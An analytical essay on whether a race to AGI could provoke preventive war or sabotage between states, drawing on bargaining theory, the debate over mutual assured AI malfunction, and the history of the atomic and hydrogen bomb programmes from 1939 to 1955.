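War destroys lives and property, so two governments that could foresee its outcome would both gain by agreeing to that outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives three reasons why sensible leaders might fight anyway. First, each side may have private information about its strength and a motive to bluff about it. Second, the object in dispute may be impossible to divide, though Fearon doubted that this explained many wars, because governments can usually add payments of some other kind. The third reason, the commitment problem, matters most for AGI. A state whose power is growing would willingly promise not to exploit that power later, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong. The declining state knows this, so it may attack while it can still fight on good terms.

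Suppose two states share a prize that yields 1 unit a year for ever, and each values next year's share at δ times this year's. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize and the declining state pays a one-off cost c. The rising state would win with probability p₁ today and p₂ after the shift in power. The most it can offer for peace today is the whole of this year's prize. In Fearon's model even that is too little, and the declining state attacks, if

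δp₂ − p₁ > (1 − δ)²c.

In an example with invented numbers, δ is 0.9, so a prize worth 1 per period is worth 10 if held for ever. The rising state's chance of winning a war goes from 30 to 70 per cent, and war reduces the declining state's payoff by 2. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. After the shift, it could expect only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 from war, and the rising state would have no reason to leave it more than that. Even if the declining state gets the whole prize this period, waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so it attacks. It would also attack if the rising state's chance of winning rose only from 30 to 36 per cent.

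The cost of war deters a preventive attack only when it is very high. With the original shift, the declining state still attacks at any cost below 6, which is six years' worth of everything in dispute, and accepts domination above that. War between nuclear powers could easily cost more than 6, which is a reason to worry more about less costly methods such as sabotage.

A government can roughly estimate p₁ by counting forces, but p₂ is a forecast, and with AGI it concerns a machine that nobody has built. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning will really increase only from 30 to 33 per cent. The rising state can then keep the peace by conceding about 77 per cent of this year's prize. But if the declining state expects that chance to reach 70 per cent, it will reject even the entire prize, and a rising state that knows the
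true figure will not understand why.

Thirty years after publishing his theory, Fearon argues in a chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a state with AGI could not use its new weapons or wealth to gain control of a well-armed nuclear rival's territory or government. In the model, this means p₂ stays close to p₁. He concludes that the fear of China getting AGI first gives the United States less reason for extreme measures than many suppose. Leaders who disagree with him could still convince themselves to start a war that his 1995 theory would predict.

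### Arming in secret

In Fearon's model, power shifts without anyone choosing it, as it might through population growth. But someone has to fund AGI, and a government that expects to be bombed for doing so may decide against it. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro rebuilt the theory around this kind of decision in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They showed that peace holds if each side can see the other arming in time. The threat of attack stops the rival from arming if an attack would be worthwhile; otherwise the rival arms and nobody attacks.

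When a state can hide that it is arming, it may gamble on finishing a weapon before it is discovered, and an adversary that knows this may attack on ambiguous evidence. Debs and Monteiro also reached the odd result that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a state would lose 50 if its rival armed and 10 by attacking. An attack that prevents 40 per cent of the harm saves 20 if the rival is arming, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that exceeds one half. An attack that prevents 80 per cent saves 40, so the chance need only exceed one quarter. A rival that armed more often than this threshold would certainly be attacked, and one that armed less often would never be attacked and could arm more often, so the rival arms at the threshold rate. If the evidence looks the same whether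 or not the rival is arming, half of the less effective attacks hit a state that is not arming, as do three quarters of the more effective ones. More effective attacks therefore reduce arming but also lead states to attack on weaker evidence. Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Much of an AI programme is hard to see. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the image cannot show whether the building is used to train a system that designs weapons or one that answers customer complaints. A cyberattack also costs far less than an invasion. If the attack in the example cost 2 instead of 10 and still prevented 80 per cent of the harm, a 5 per cent suspicion would justify it, and 19 in 20 such attacks would hit a state that was not doing what the attacker feared. This is probably the theory's most worrying implication for AI. It depends on the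 attack being both low-cost and effective, and Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, points out that attacks small enough to conceal may not achieve much.

### Weapons that may never arrive

In *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe dropped the assumption that the new weapon is certain to arrive. They found that when one side already has the weapon, war is more likely if the expected shift in power is large, probable and durable. When neither side has it, war is more likely if one side stands to gain more than the other, and if both fear that a war will follow once either succeeds.

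To add this uncertainty to the earlier example, suppose the rise from 30 to 70 per cent has a fixed chance of happening each year. If the chance is zero, the rising state can keep the peace by giving up half of the annual prize. At 5 per cent a year it has to give up 68 per cent of the prize, and at 10 per cent, 86 per cent. Above about 14 per cent, even the whole prize is not enough, and the declining state attacks. If war costs 5 instead of 2, this limit rises to about 44 per cent.

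Confidence that AGI will arrive cancelled out of the simplest racing model, but here it determines how much a government's rival must concede to avoid an attack. A forecast that raises the government's estimate of that probability from 5 to 10 per cent may force the rival into much larger concessions even if it doesn't start a war, and the rival will resent them if it thinks the forecast is silly.

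Bas and Coe returned to the subject in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), which models a state that observes a rival's programme imperfectly over time. The observing state has good reason to leave a young programme alone, because it may fail on its own, and to attack only once it believes success is near. For AGI, this would concentrate the danger in the period just before success. But a government needs some idea of when that period begins, and AI experts disagree about that even when they are looking at the same systems.

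### Preventing a monopoly or keeping one

Burdette and Demelash applied this theory to AI. They assumed, as the technologists did, that AGI would radically alter the balance of power, and asked how leaders would respond. Clark quotes the four variables in their framework: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well the various preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems.

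The last variable relaxes the assumption in Fearon's model that a state that becomes stronger always uses its strength to demand more. Leaders may not expect this of every rival. Britain, for example, let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war. A government has more reason to attack preventively if it expects a stronger rival to attack it or make intolerable demands, even if the rival plans neither.

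Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios for preventive action and estimated that the absolute probability of war is low. Because they accept the premise of AGI, their estimate is more reassuring than the same estimate would be from AGI sceptics. They judged that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

Although the state that is losing has more to fear, it would have to attack on the basis of a forecast, against a rival that can probably hit back. A state that already has AGI knows what it is worth, may have better means of attack, and may believe that AGI protects it from retaliation. If Burdette and Demelash are right that the leader is more likely to attack, the usual worry about Chinese sabotage of American data centres concerns the less likely case. The more dangerous moment might come just after an American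 success, with a Chinese project some months behind. Mueller's *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) considers both how leaders would respond to a rival about to win and how they would respond to a challenge after winning themselves.

Clark oversimplifies the framework by reducing it to whether leaders are "AGI-pilled". That belief mainly affects the shift in power they expect. A leader can be certain that AGI will transform the world and still not attack, because no available attack would work or because every attack that would work would have unacceptable consequences. Believing that AGI will be powerful also doesn't mean believing that it will spread quickly. Clark himself explains that if AI spreads slowly through an economy and an army, a state that is behind may feel that it has time to catch up. A leader who expects AGI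 to be immensely powerful but slow to spread therefore has less reason to attack than one who expects something weaker that arrives all at once.

### Why a laggard might wait

Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that an AI race can cause a war only if AI gives leaders a motive to use force and they then decide that using it is a good idea. Discussion of AI and war tends to consider only the motive, even though states have always had plenty of reasons to dislike one another and wars between them are rare. Mueller sees no reason why deterrence should work less well for disputes over AI unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

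Mueller gives beliefs more weight than the true rate of progress because a leader deciding whether to attack compares the future they expect with a war to the one they expect without it, and can be wrong about either. He cites Japan's leaders in 1941, who started a disastrous war because the peace on offer looked worse to them. He thinks it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI would feel much the same.

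The four capabilities that enthusiasts expect from AGI would create different pressures for preventive attack. Explosive economic growth takes time to turn into armed forces, so a rival would have some years to respond. Irresistible offensive weapons are more alarming, but a state that can still retaliate after being hit can deter their use. Near-perfect defences would remove that deterrent by protecting the leader from retaliation. A rival that believes such defences are coming has to act before they are finished. A government might also fear tools for manipulating its politics, even if it thought its missiles were safe.

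A laggard may also not want to stop the leader. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to be a fast follower and try to use the technology better than the Americans. A government with that plan would want the leader's laboratories to stay intact and well staffed, and would gain far more from spying on them than from sabotaging them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private company.

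The plan works only if the follower can keep up. Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, thinks China might expect to keep up if progress is fairly slow, or if it can steal a model's weights (the numerical parameters that a trained AI system runs on). But he notes that China has less computing power, so it might not be able to compete even with the same model. If the follower is relying on stolen weights, better security at American companies would protect the lead but also remove the follower's peaceful alternative to attacking.

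Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter an attack. Mueller says a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI sector to destroy the leader's, like a chess player giving up a rook for a queen. The leader therefore has to threaten something worse than an equal loss, but the more extreme the threat, the less believable it is as a response to minor sabotage. If the attacker expects to remain anonymous, the threat may have no effect.

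States can also attack AI infrastructure for reasons unrelated to a race. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Mueller had allowed for such attacks, giving the example of a war over Taiwan in which either side might strike the other's AI sector to weaken its opponent or force concessions. An attack on a data centre is therefore poor evidence that the attacker feared AGI.

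### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, the threat to sabotage any state's bid for sole dominance. The sabotage could range from covert operations against training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They argue that such mutual threats are already the default between great powers and that governments should make the arrangement more stable. They named it after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

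Delaney's analysis for IAPS breaks the proposal into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that, if so, China will sabotage American AI severely enough to delay it by at least six months. The third is that the United States will then back down before risking a world war. Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 per cent and the other two about 60 per cent each, assuming the earlier claims are true. The probability that all three are true is therefore about 25 per cent.

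The figures are one analyst's guesses, but the sequence is useful because each step depends on what a government believes. The first claim holds only if Chinese leaders take seriously a scenario that sounds like science fiction, in which a small lead grows rapidly once AI can do AI research. Delaney expects them to understand this better as AI improves. He adds that the speed of this growth matters. If it is too fast, China may not notice until it is too late, and if it is too slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate other countries. He thinks a transition lasting months or years would give China a reason to act and time to do it.

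Chinese leaders would also have to believe that the United States would use its advantage against them. Delaney doubts that America could credibly promise not to, because the pressures that normally hold a state to its word would no longer apply. One suggestion is to give American AI systems a rule that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments and must block any successor without the same rule. This addresses Fearon's problem because it tries to bind the rising state before it has risen, but Beijing would need to trust code written by its adversary. Delaney also observes that a state able to dominate another might choose not to if it would lose trade or put a few of its own cities at risk. A government can fear for its survival even while its scientists disagree about the technology and no one knows whether domination is possible.

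The claim that China would act on this fear has attracted the heaviest criticism. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the objections he made with Rehman and colleagues. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither would have good enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious moment to attack, because no single event marks the arrival of superintelligence.

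Delaney answers some of these objections. An attacker does not have to destroy everything, since advanced computing is still concentrated in places that are fairly easy to sabotage. A vague threshold can also deter. Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. But the reply about thresholds does not solve the intelligence problem, because a training run that might lead to superintelligence can look much like one that will not, whereas an aircraft in the wrong airspace is visible on radar.

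Sabotage also only delays the shift in power. In the numerical example of Fearon's theory, the shift reduces the declining state's payoff by 4, and delaying it for a year avoids about a tenth of that loss. Sabotage would be worthwhile only if the losses it caused that state, including those from retaliation, totalled less than 0.4, and the state would face the same decision again the following year. Cyberattacks might meet that condition repeatedly, but missile strikes on American soil almost certainly would not. Delaney accepts that the likelihood of an attack falls sharply as its severity increases.

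Whether the United States would then back down depends on what its leaders think China would do next. Delaney notes that Beijing has a history of issuing "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might think it was bluffing. China could show it was serious by escalating gradually, and it might make it easier for the United States to back down by offering to limit its own AI development. American leaders might still refuse to look weak, or might move the work to hardened underground sites and continue. If China expected such defiance, it would have less reason to act in the first place.

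Rehman and colleagues also argue that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes may be able to prevent the strike, so the threat would fail when it is most needed. Each side would therefore have to watch the other constantly for signs of a final sprint, and they warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This is in some tension with their argument that the threat is not credible, because if both governments knew that no attack could work, neither would need to be ready to strike at short notice. The two objections are consistent only if governments are unsure whether an attack would work, which describes the present well.

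Mazarr also disputes the comparison with the Cold War. Nuclear peace, in his view, rested on both sides knowing that a first strike would fail to prevent retaliation. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, the first strike is what is supposed to keep the peace. I find this the most damaging of the objections,

 because it means that the arrangement would reward whichever government acted sooner on its suspicions.

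On Delaney's account, anyone who nevertheless wants such a standoff should want American companies to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that China can see what they are doing and sabotage it without missiles. They should also want companies to build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and want someone to make Beijing more worried about superintelligence than it is. People who would rather see the United States race ahead should do nearly the reverse, by hardening the data centres and persuading China that it has nothing to fear. Verification research, which would help governments check whether a rival was keeping to an agreement, is useful on either view.

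### Restraint, resilience and Rideout

Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would show restraint in using new capabilities. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind, and make its society much harder to damage, for example by protecting power grids and rehearsing how to operate when systems fail. He does not expect promises alone to overcome the distrust between the two countries, so his proposal relies mainly on resilience.

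His case rests on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single advance gives one side an overwhelming advantage. He expects that discoveries will still have to be tested and goods manufactured. He thinks the likelier dangers are AI-assisted terrorism and systems escaping control, and that bombing a rival's data centres would not help against most of these.

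Mazarr accepts that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, but he thinks progress will be so obviously gradual and uneven that leaders on both sides will stay calm. This expectation is the weakest part of his argument. If leaders reliably judged progress correctly, a theory of mistaken attack would be much less necessary. He allows that crossing a single dramatic threshold could change their minds, but a leader who mistakenly believed one had been crossed might react the same way.

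Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy of April 2026 relies less on predicting the technology. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The aim is to keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Unlike Mazarr's pledges, these measures do not depend on a rival's trust. They could still alarm a rival, since Beijing may see a system for countering Chinese weapons as part of a plan to attack. Mueller, in a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, is more comfortable with purely protective measures, most of which add little to a state's offensive power.

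Resilience and reassurance can also conflict. As Mueller points out, a state cannot maximise its protection and also stay vulnerable enough to reassure its rival. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, hardening makes attacks less effective, so a suspicious government needs stronger evidence before an attack is worthwhile, and innocent states are safer. But hardening also makes it safer to run a dangerous programme in secret. This trade-off is acceptable to someone who thinks mistaken attacks are the main danger, but not to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want the threat of sabotage to restrain a reckless project.

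Dispersing data centres and burying some of them would take years. By Fearon's logic, a rival already considering an attack would have a reason to strike before the work was finished, because its chances of success would be falling. Such hardening is therefore safest while the rival still doubts that AGI is close, but companies and governments are also least willing to pay for it then.

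## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939–1955

Historians can compare what governments believed about the first nuclear weapons with the truth, which nobody can yet do for AGI. The physics is settled and many of the files are open. The United States raced against a German bomb programme that hardly existed, and a few years later it committed to a hydrogen bomb when the only design it had would not work.

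### How little uranium a bomb would need

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, two or three more neutrons fly out and may split other nuclei. In a small lump, too many of them escape through the surface for the reaction to keep going. The smallest amount that sustains the reaction is the critical mass. By early 1940 physicists had good reason to think that uranium-235, an isotope that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, split most readily. But nobody had separated enough of it to measure its critical mass. If a bomb needed tonnes of uranium-235, no country could make one in time for the war.

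In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. They assumed that almost every collision between a neutron and a uranium-235 nucleus would split the nucleus, so a neutron would travel only 2.6 centimetres before causing a fission. A sphere with a radius of 2.1 centimetres, weighing 600 grams, would then be critical. They suggested about a kilogram for a bomb.

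The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Mass rises with the cube of the radius, so a fourfold error in the radius explains most of the gap. Frisch and Peierls were also too optimistic about separating the isotopes. They proposed using 100,000 heated tubes to yield 100 grams a day. The German chemist Paul Harteck tried this method and gave it up in the autumn of 1941 because it worked much less well with uranium gas than he had expected.

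*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) still judges their analysis fundamentally sound. They correctly saw that fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 would release enormous energy before the material flew apart. But an official deciding whether to fund a bomb also needs to know how much uranium it requires. At 100 grams a day, producing their estimated one kilogram would take ten days, while producing the correct amount, 46 kilograms, would take fifteen months. With the correct figure, the memorandum might not have persuaded anyone.

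The same mistake made Germany look more dangerous. If a bomb needed so little uranium, the separation plant, as Frisch and Peierls wrote, "need not be of such a size as to attract attention", so Britain could learn little from failing to find one. They had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of the bomb, and allowed that perhaps nobody had, but the underlying data were public. Because they knew of no shelter that would protect a population, they argued that the best reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb, and that it would be too late to start building one once Germany had its own.

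The MAUD Committee (1941), which the British government set up to examine the idea, wrote that its members had begun "with more skepticism than belief". By the summer of 1941 they had concluded that a bomb would need about 11 kilograms of uranium-235, that a plant to make three bombs a month would cost £5 million, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. Their further argument, which did not depend on there being a German programme, was that the work would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because every country would be afraid to go without so decisive a weapon.

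American scientists were less sure. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of 1945, records that by the spring of 1940 experiments had not settled whether a chain reaction was possible. OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a US government history, says that a draft of the British report reached Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, in July 1941, just after he had received a disappointing report from American scientists. In November a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that with every possible effort the country might have a significant number of bombs in three or four years. The United States bombed Hiroshima three years and nine months later. The committee's cost estimate was much less accurate. It put the separation plant at no more than $100 million, but the complex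 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion.

### Why Germany did not try

In February 1942 a German army report on uranium estimated the critical mass for a bomb at 10 to 100 kilograms. The Americans had given Roosevelt almost the same range three months earlier, so the estimate cannot by itself explain why the United States went ahead and Germany did not.

The Germans judged the timescale differently. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the army had to concentrate on projects that would yield results within about nine months. On 26 February 1942 Heisenberg, in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, told senior officials that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive "of unimaginable force", though very hard to obtain, and that a reactor would produce another explosive, now called plutonium, that was easier to extract. He added that American research seemed to be putting considerable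 emphasis on separating uranium. His listeners now had reason to think the weapon was possible and a hint that the enemy was working on it, but they still did not race to build one. In June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded that no bomb would be ready during the war.

He was probably right about Germany. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) compares German resources with those used by the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. It finds that a uranium bomb was out of reach. A few plutonium bombs might have been ready by 1944 if Germany had begun a large, well-organised project by about the middle of 1940, though the paper judges success very unlikely even then. That chance had passed by the time Speer took an interest.

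The serious German mistake was to underestimate the enemy's ability to build a bomb. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016), Heisenberg thought that a wartime bomb was probably beyond Germany's adversaries too. He heard the news of Hiroshima while in British custody at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones, and at first did not believe the bomb was nuclear.

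The Farm Hall recordings started a long argument about what Heisenberg had known. That evening he explained the bomb to the chemist Otto Hahn with a rough model that implied a critical radius of 54 centimetres, or about 12 tonnes of uranium. Eight days later he gave his fellow prisoners a lecture using a different method, which gave a radius of 6.2 centimetres, or about 19 kilograms. *The German Uranium Project* (Bethe, 2000) concludes that Heisenberg had not known how to calculate the critical mass and so could not have been working on a bomb. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present to the German Military* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) replies that he could have derived a fair estimate from his own report of 1939–40, and that he used the rough model only because Hahn was not a physicist. In either case, the army's report gave a figure in kilograms, so officials are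 unlikely to have been deterred by a belief that a bomb needed tonnes of uranium.

Accounts differ on why nobody in Germany properly did the calculations that Frisch and Peierls had done in a few days. The historian Mark Walker thinks the German scientists worked as hard as their resources allowed. Popp and de Klerk (2023) argue in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* that they held back so as not to interest politicians in a bomb. In their later article with Reed, they say more cautiously that the motives will never be known. Gottstein, who spent twenty years at an institute that Heisenberg directed, describes Heisenberg as relieved that he never had to choose. The scale of the work is less open to dispute. It occupied fewer than a hundred people and cost about a thousandth of what the Americans spent.

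Popp and colleagues consider the lack of a German equivalent to the Frisch–Peierls memorandum the greatest obstacle to a German bomb, because it left officials with no basis for committing large resources. This supports the view that beliefs matter, since physicists with much the same training reached such different conclusions. But Germany also had less electricity and fewer engineers, and the Allies were bombing it. Even if a similar memorandum had persuaded Speer to start a bomb project, the project might have failed.

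### Racing a programme that hardly existed

Scientists raised the threat of a German atomic bomb with the White House before they had a bomb of their own to propose. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted largely by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. The letter warned that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. Germany had indeed banned the exports, and a small research group was behind the ban, but there was no German bomb project.

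Roosevelt appointed a committee, whose first grant was $6,000. The large sums came only after the MAUD report persuaded Bush that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. In this case, fear of a rival led to little funding until officials also believed the weapon was feasible.

Those who had worked with the German physicists were often the most frightened. The physicist Eugene Wigner warned that Germany could have six plutonium bombs before the end of 1942. He and others assumed that their former colleagues had also recognized that a bomb was feasible and had acted on it.

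There was evidence against this, some of it published. German journals printed about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people whom any bomb project would have needed. Peierls went through the early ones for British intelligence and found no sign of a crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote to a security officer about a German paper that seemed to show ignorance of something vital to the bomb, but he warned that the ignorance might be feigned. As Popp and colleagues accept, no prudent intelligence officer could have treated such papers as proof. Reassuring evidence is always open to this objection, which is strongest when the feared weapon would be terrible.

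In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the American intelligence mission Alsos, read the papers that a colleague of Heisenberg had left behind in Strasbourg. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not close to one. By the time Germany surrendered, Alsos had confirmed this and captured the most advanced German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction.

Work at Los Alamos did not slow. The Manhattan Project's workforce had peaked at about 125,000 that summer, its first large reactor had just started, and the war with Japan was still going on. Popp and colleagues emphasize momentum as a reason the work continued. But as early as May 1943, while fear of Germany was still strong, the committee that oversaw the project had discussed the Japanese fleet at Truk as a first target.

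Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience. He had joined to deter a German bomb with an Allied one, the reason Frisch and Peierls had given. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain that Christmas. In an essay published in 1985, he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, but this account rests on his memory alone, some forty years later. Rotblat wrote that many of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, while some hoped it would save American lives in the Pacific and a few feared for their careers.

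The episode shows that a mistaken belief may be corrected too late to stop the project it started. Because the war with Japan was an obvious reason to continue, we cannot conclude from it that budgets or prestige would have kept the project going in peacetime.

### Flyorov and the silent journals

Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that they were secretly trying to make a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

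Flyorov was right, but with some luck. Popp and de Klerk date the silence to the middle of 1940, when American physicists agreed among themselves to hold back their papers. Their government did not decide to try for a bomb until more than a year later. If Flyorov had made the same search early in 1941, he would have found much the same gap and wrongly drawn the same conclusion.

It is hard to say how much his letter mattered. Soviet spies had already obtained the substance of the MAUD report in 1941. The Soviet Union restarted uranium research on a small scale in September 1942 and made it a top priority only after Hiroshima. Soviet scientists also correctly inferred that Heisenberg was not building a bomb for Germany, because he had found time to edit a book on cosmic rays in the middle of the war.

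German intelligence seems to have missed much larger signs of the American bomb project. By the end of the war, the factories at Oak Ridge were using close to 1 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States. Officials who had already decided that nobody could build a bomb in time had little reason to look for them.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Within weeks, US officials were arguing over whether to respond by building a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super", which would get most of its energy from joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones.

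The General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists under Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met at the end of October and unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Its members gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years. But they objected that the bomb would have no natural limit on its size and would be useful mainly for killing civilians, and that making its fuel would take reactor capacity away from ordinary atomic bombs. They thought the American stock of atomic bombs would still be an adequate reply if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb first. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon outright. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought instruments would probably detect any test that broke the pledge.

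Edward Teller, who had worked on the Super since 1942, led the scientists who favored building it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. On 31 January 1950, President Truman met the three officials he had asked for advice. By their accounts, the meeting took about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could do it, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

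He did not ask whether they would hold back if America did. The British officer who wrote about the Seistan railway in 1903 had not considered this possibility either. Fermi and Rabi had considered it, and they relied on detection, as RAND's repeated game later did in showing that restraint can last if cheating brings only a short head start.

Truman had committed the country to a weapon that nobody knew how to build. In Teller's design, an atomic bomb would ignite one end of a long container of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the burning would spread along it. The calculations behind the design were very incomplete. During 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett worked through the ignition step by hand and found that it would need far more tritium, a scarce and expensive fuel, than Teller had assumed. John von Neumann's computer calculations gave the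 same result. Ulam and Fermi then found that even if the fuel caught fire, the burning would probably die out.

Early in 1951, Ulam suggested using one bomb to compress a second stage before igniting it, and Teller saw that the radiation from the first explosion could do the compressing. Oppenheimer later called the new design "technically so sweet" that one could not argue against trying it. In 1949 he had thought the Super more likely than not to work, but he opposed it until he could see how it would work. His change of mind does not fit the simple view that leaders race to build a weapon because they think it is feasible.

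Each side then carried out tests that the other could easily misread.

| Test | Yield | What the device was |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1 November 1952 | 10.4 megatons | The first full test of the two-stage design. It used refrigerated liquid fuel, weighed over 70 tonnes and could not serve as a weapon. |
| Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 | about 0.4 megatons | A single-stage bomb with layers of fusion fuel. Most of its energy came from fission. An aircraft could carry it, but the design could not grow to many megatons. |
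| United States, 1 March 1954 | 15 megatons | A two-stage device with solid fuel, the basis for practical weapons. |
| Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 1.6 megatons | A true two-stage bomb, dropped from an aircraft. |

Four days before the 1953 test, the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, announced that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. If any bomb with fusion fuel counted, the Soviet Union had caught up within a year and could even claim the first one that an aircraft could carry. But it was three years behind on the two-stage design, which made unlimited yields possible. The public could not tell the two kinds of bomb apart, although American scientists could by analysing the fallout.

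Truman's advisers were right that the Soviet Union could build the weapon and was trying to. Soviet physicists had studied a version of Teller's failed design since the 1940s, and Andrei Sakharov had proposed the layered bomb in 1948. It is less clear whether American restraint would have changed anything. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken it for a trick or a sign of weakness and continued the work. Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the American programme, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that waiting would still have been safe. The United States tested a half-megaton pure fission bomb in November 1952, and York thought it could have matched a Soviet hydrogen bomb soon after seeing one. Sakharov and York could both be right, in which case Truman's haste gained little even though Stalin would not have returned his restraint.

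### Four years of monopoly

The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 is the nearest thing to a direct test of first-mover advantage. Officials disagreed widely about how long it would last. In September 1944 Bush and James Conant, his deputy, told the secretary of war that another country could catch up in three or four years. Groves expected it to take about twenty years, because he thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and precision industry. In July 1949, the month before the first Soviet test, American intelligence still gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable.

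Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors, which took most of the four years between the first American and Soviet tests.

The American monopoly on the bomb brought less than US leaders had hoped. The United States used the bomb against Japan, though historians still disagree about how much it contributed to the surrender. The Soviet Union then tightened its control of eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded Berlin that June. American bombs may have deterred him from going further, but nobody has shown that he intended to.

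One reason is that the advantage was smaller than it looked. In July 1945 Groves expected the United States to have about a dozen bombs by the end of the year. A year later it had about nine, none of them assembled, and when the Berlin blockade began it had about fifty. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously hinder its army's advance into western Europe.

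That study helps explain why the United States did not use its lead to stop the Soviet programme. It had a motive, since a rising power could not promise not to use its future bombs. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a truly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly power's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the White House disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended the head of its war college after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

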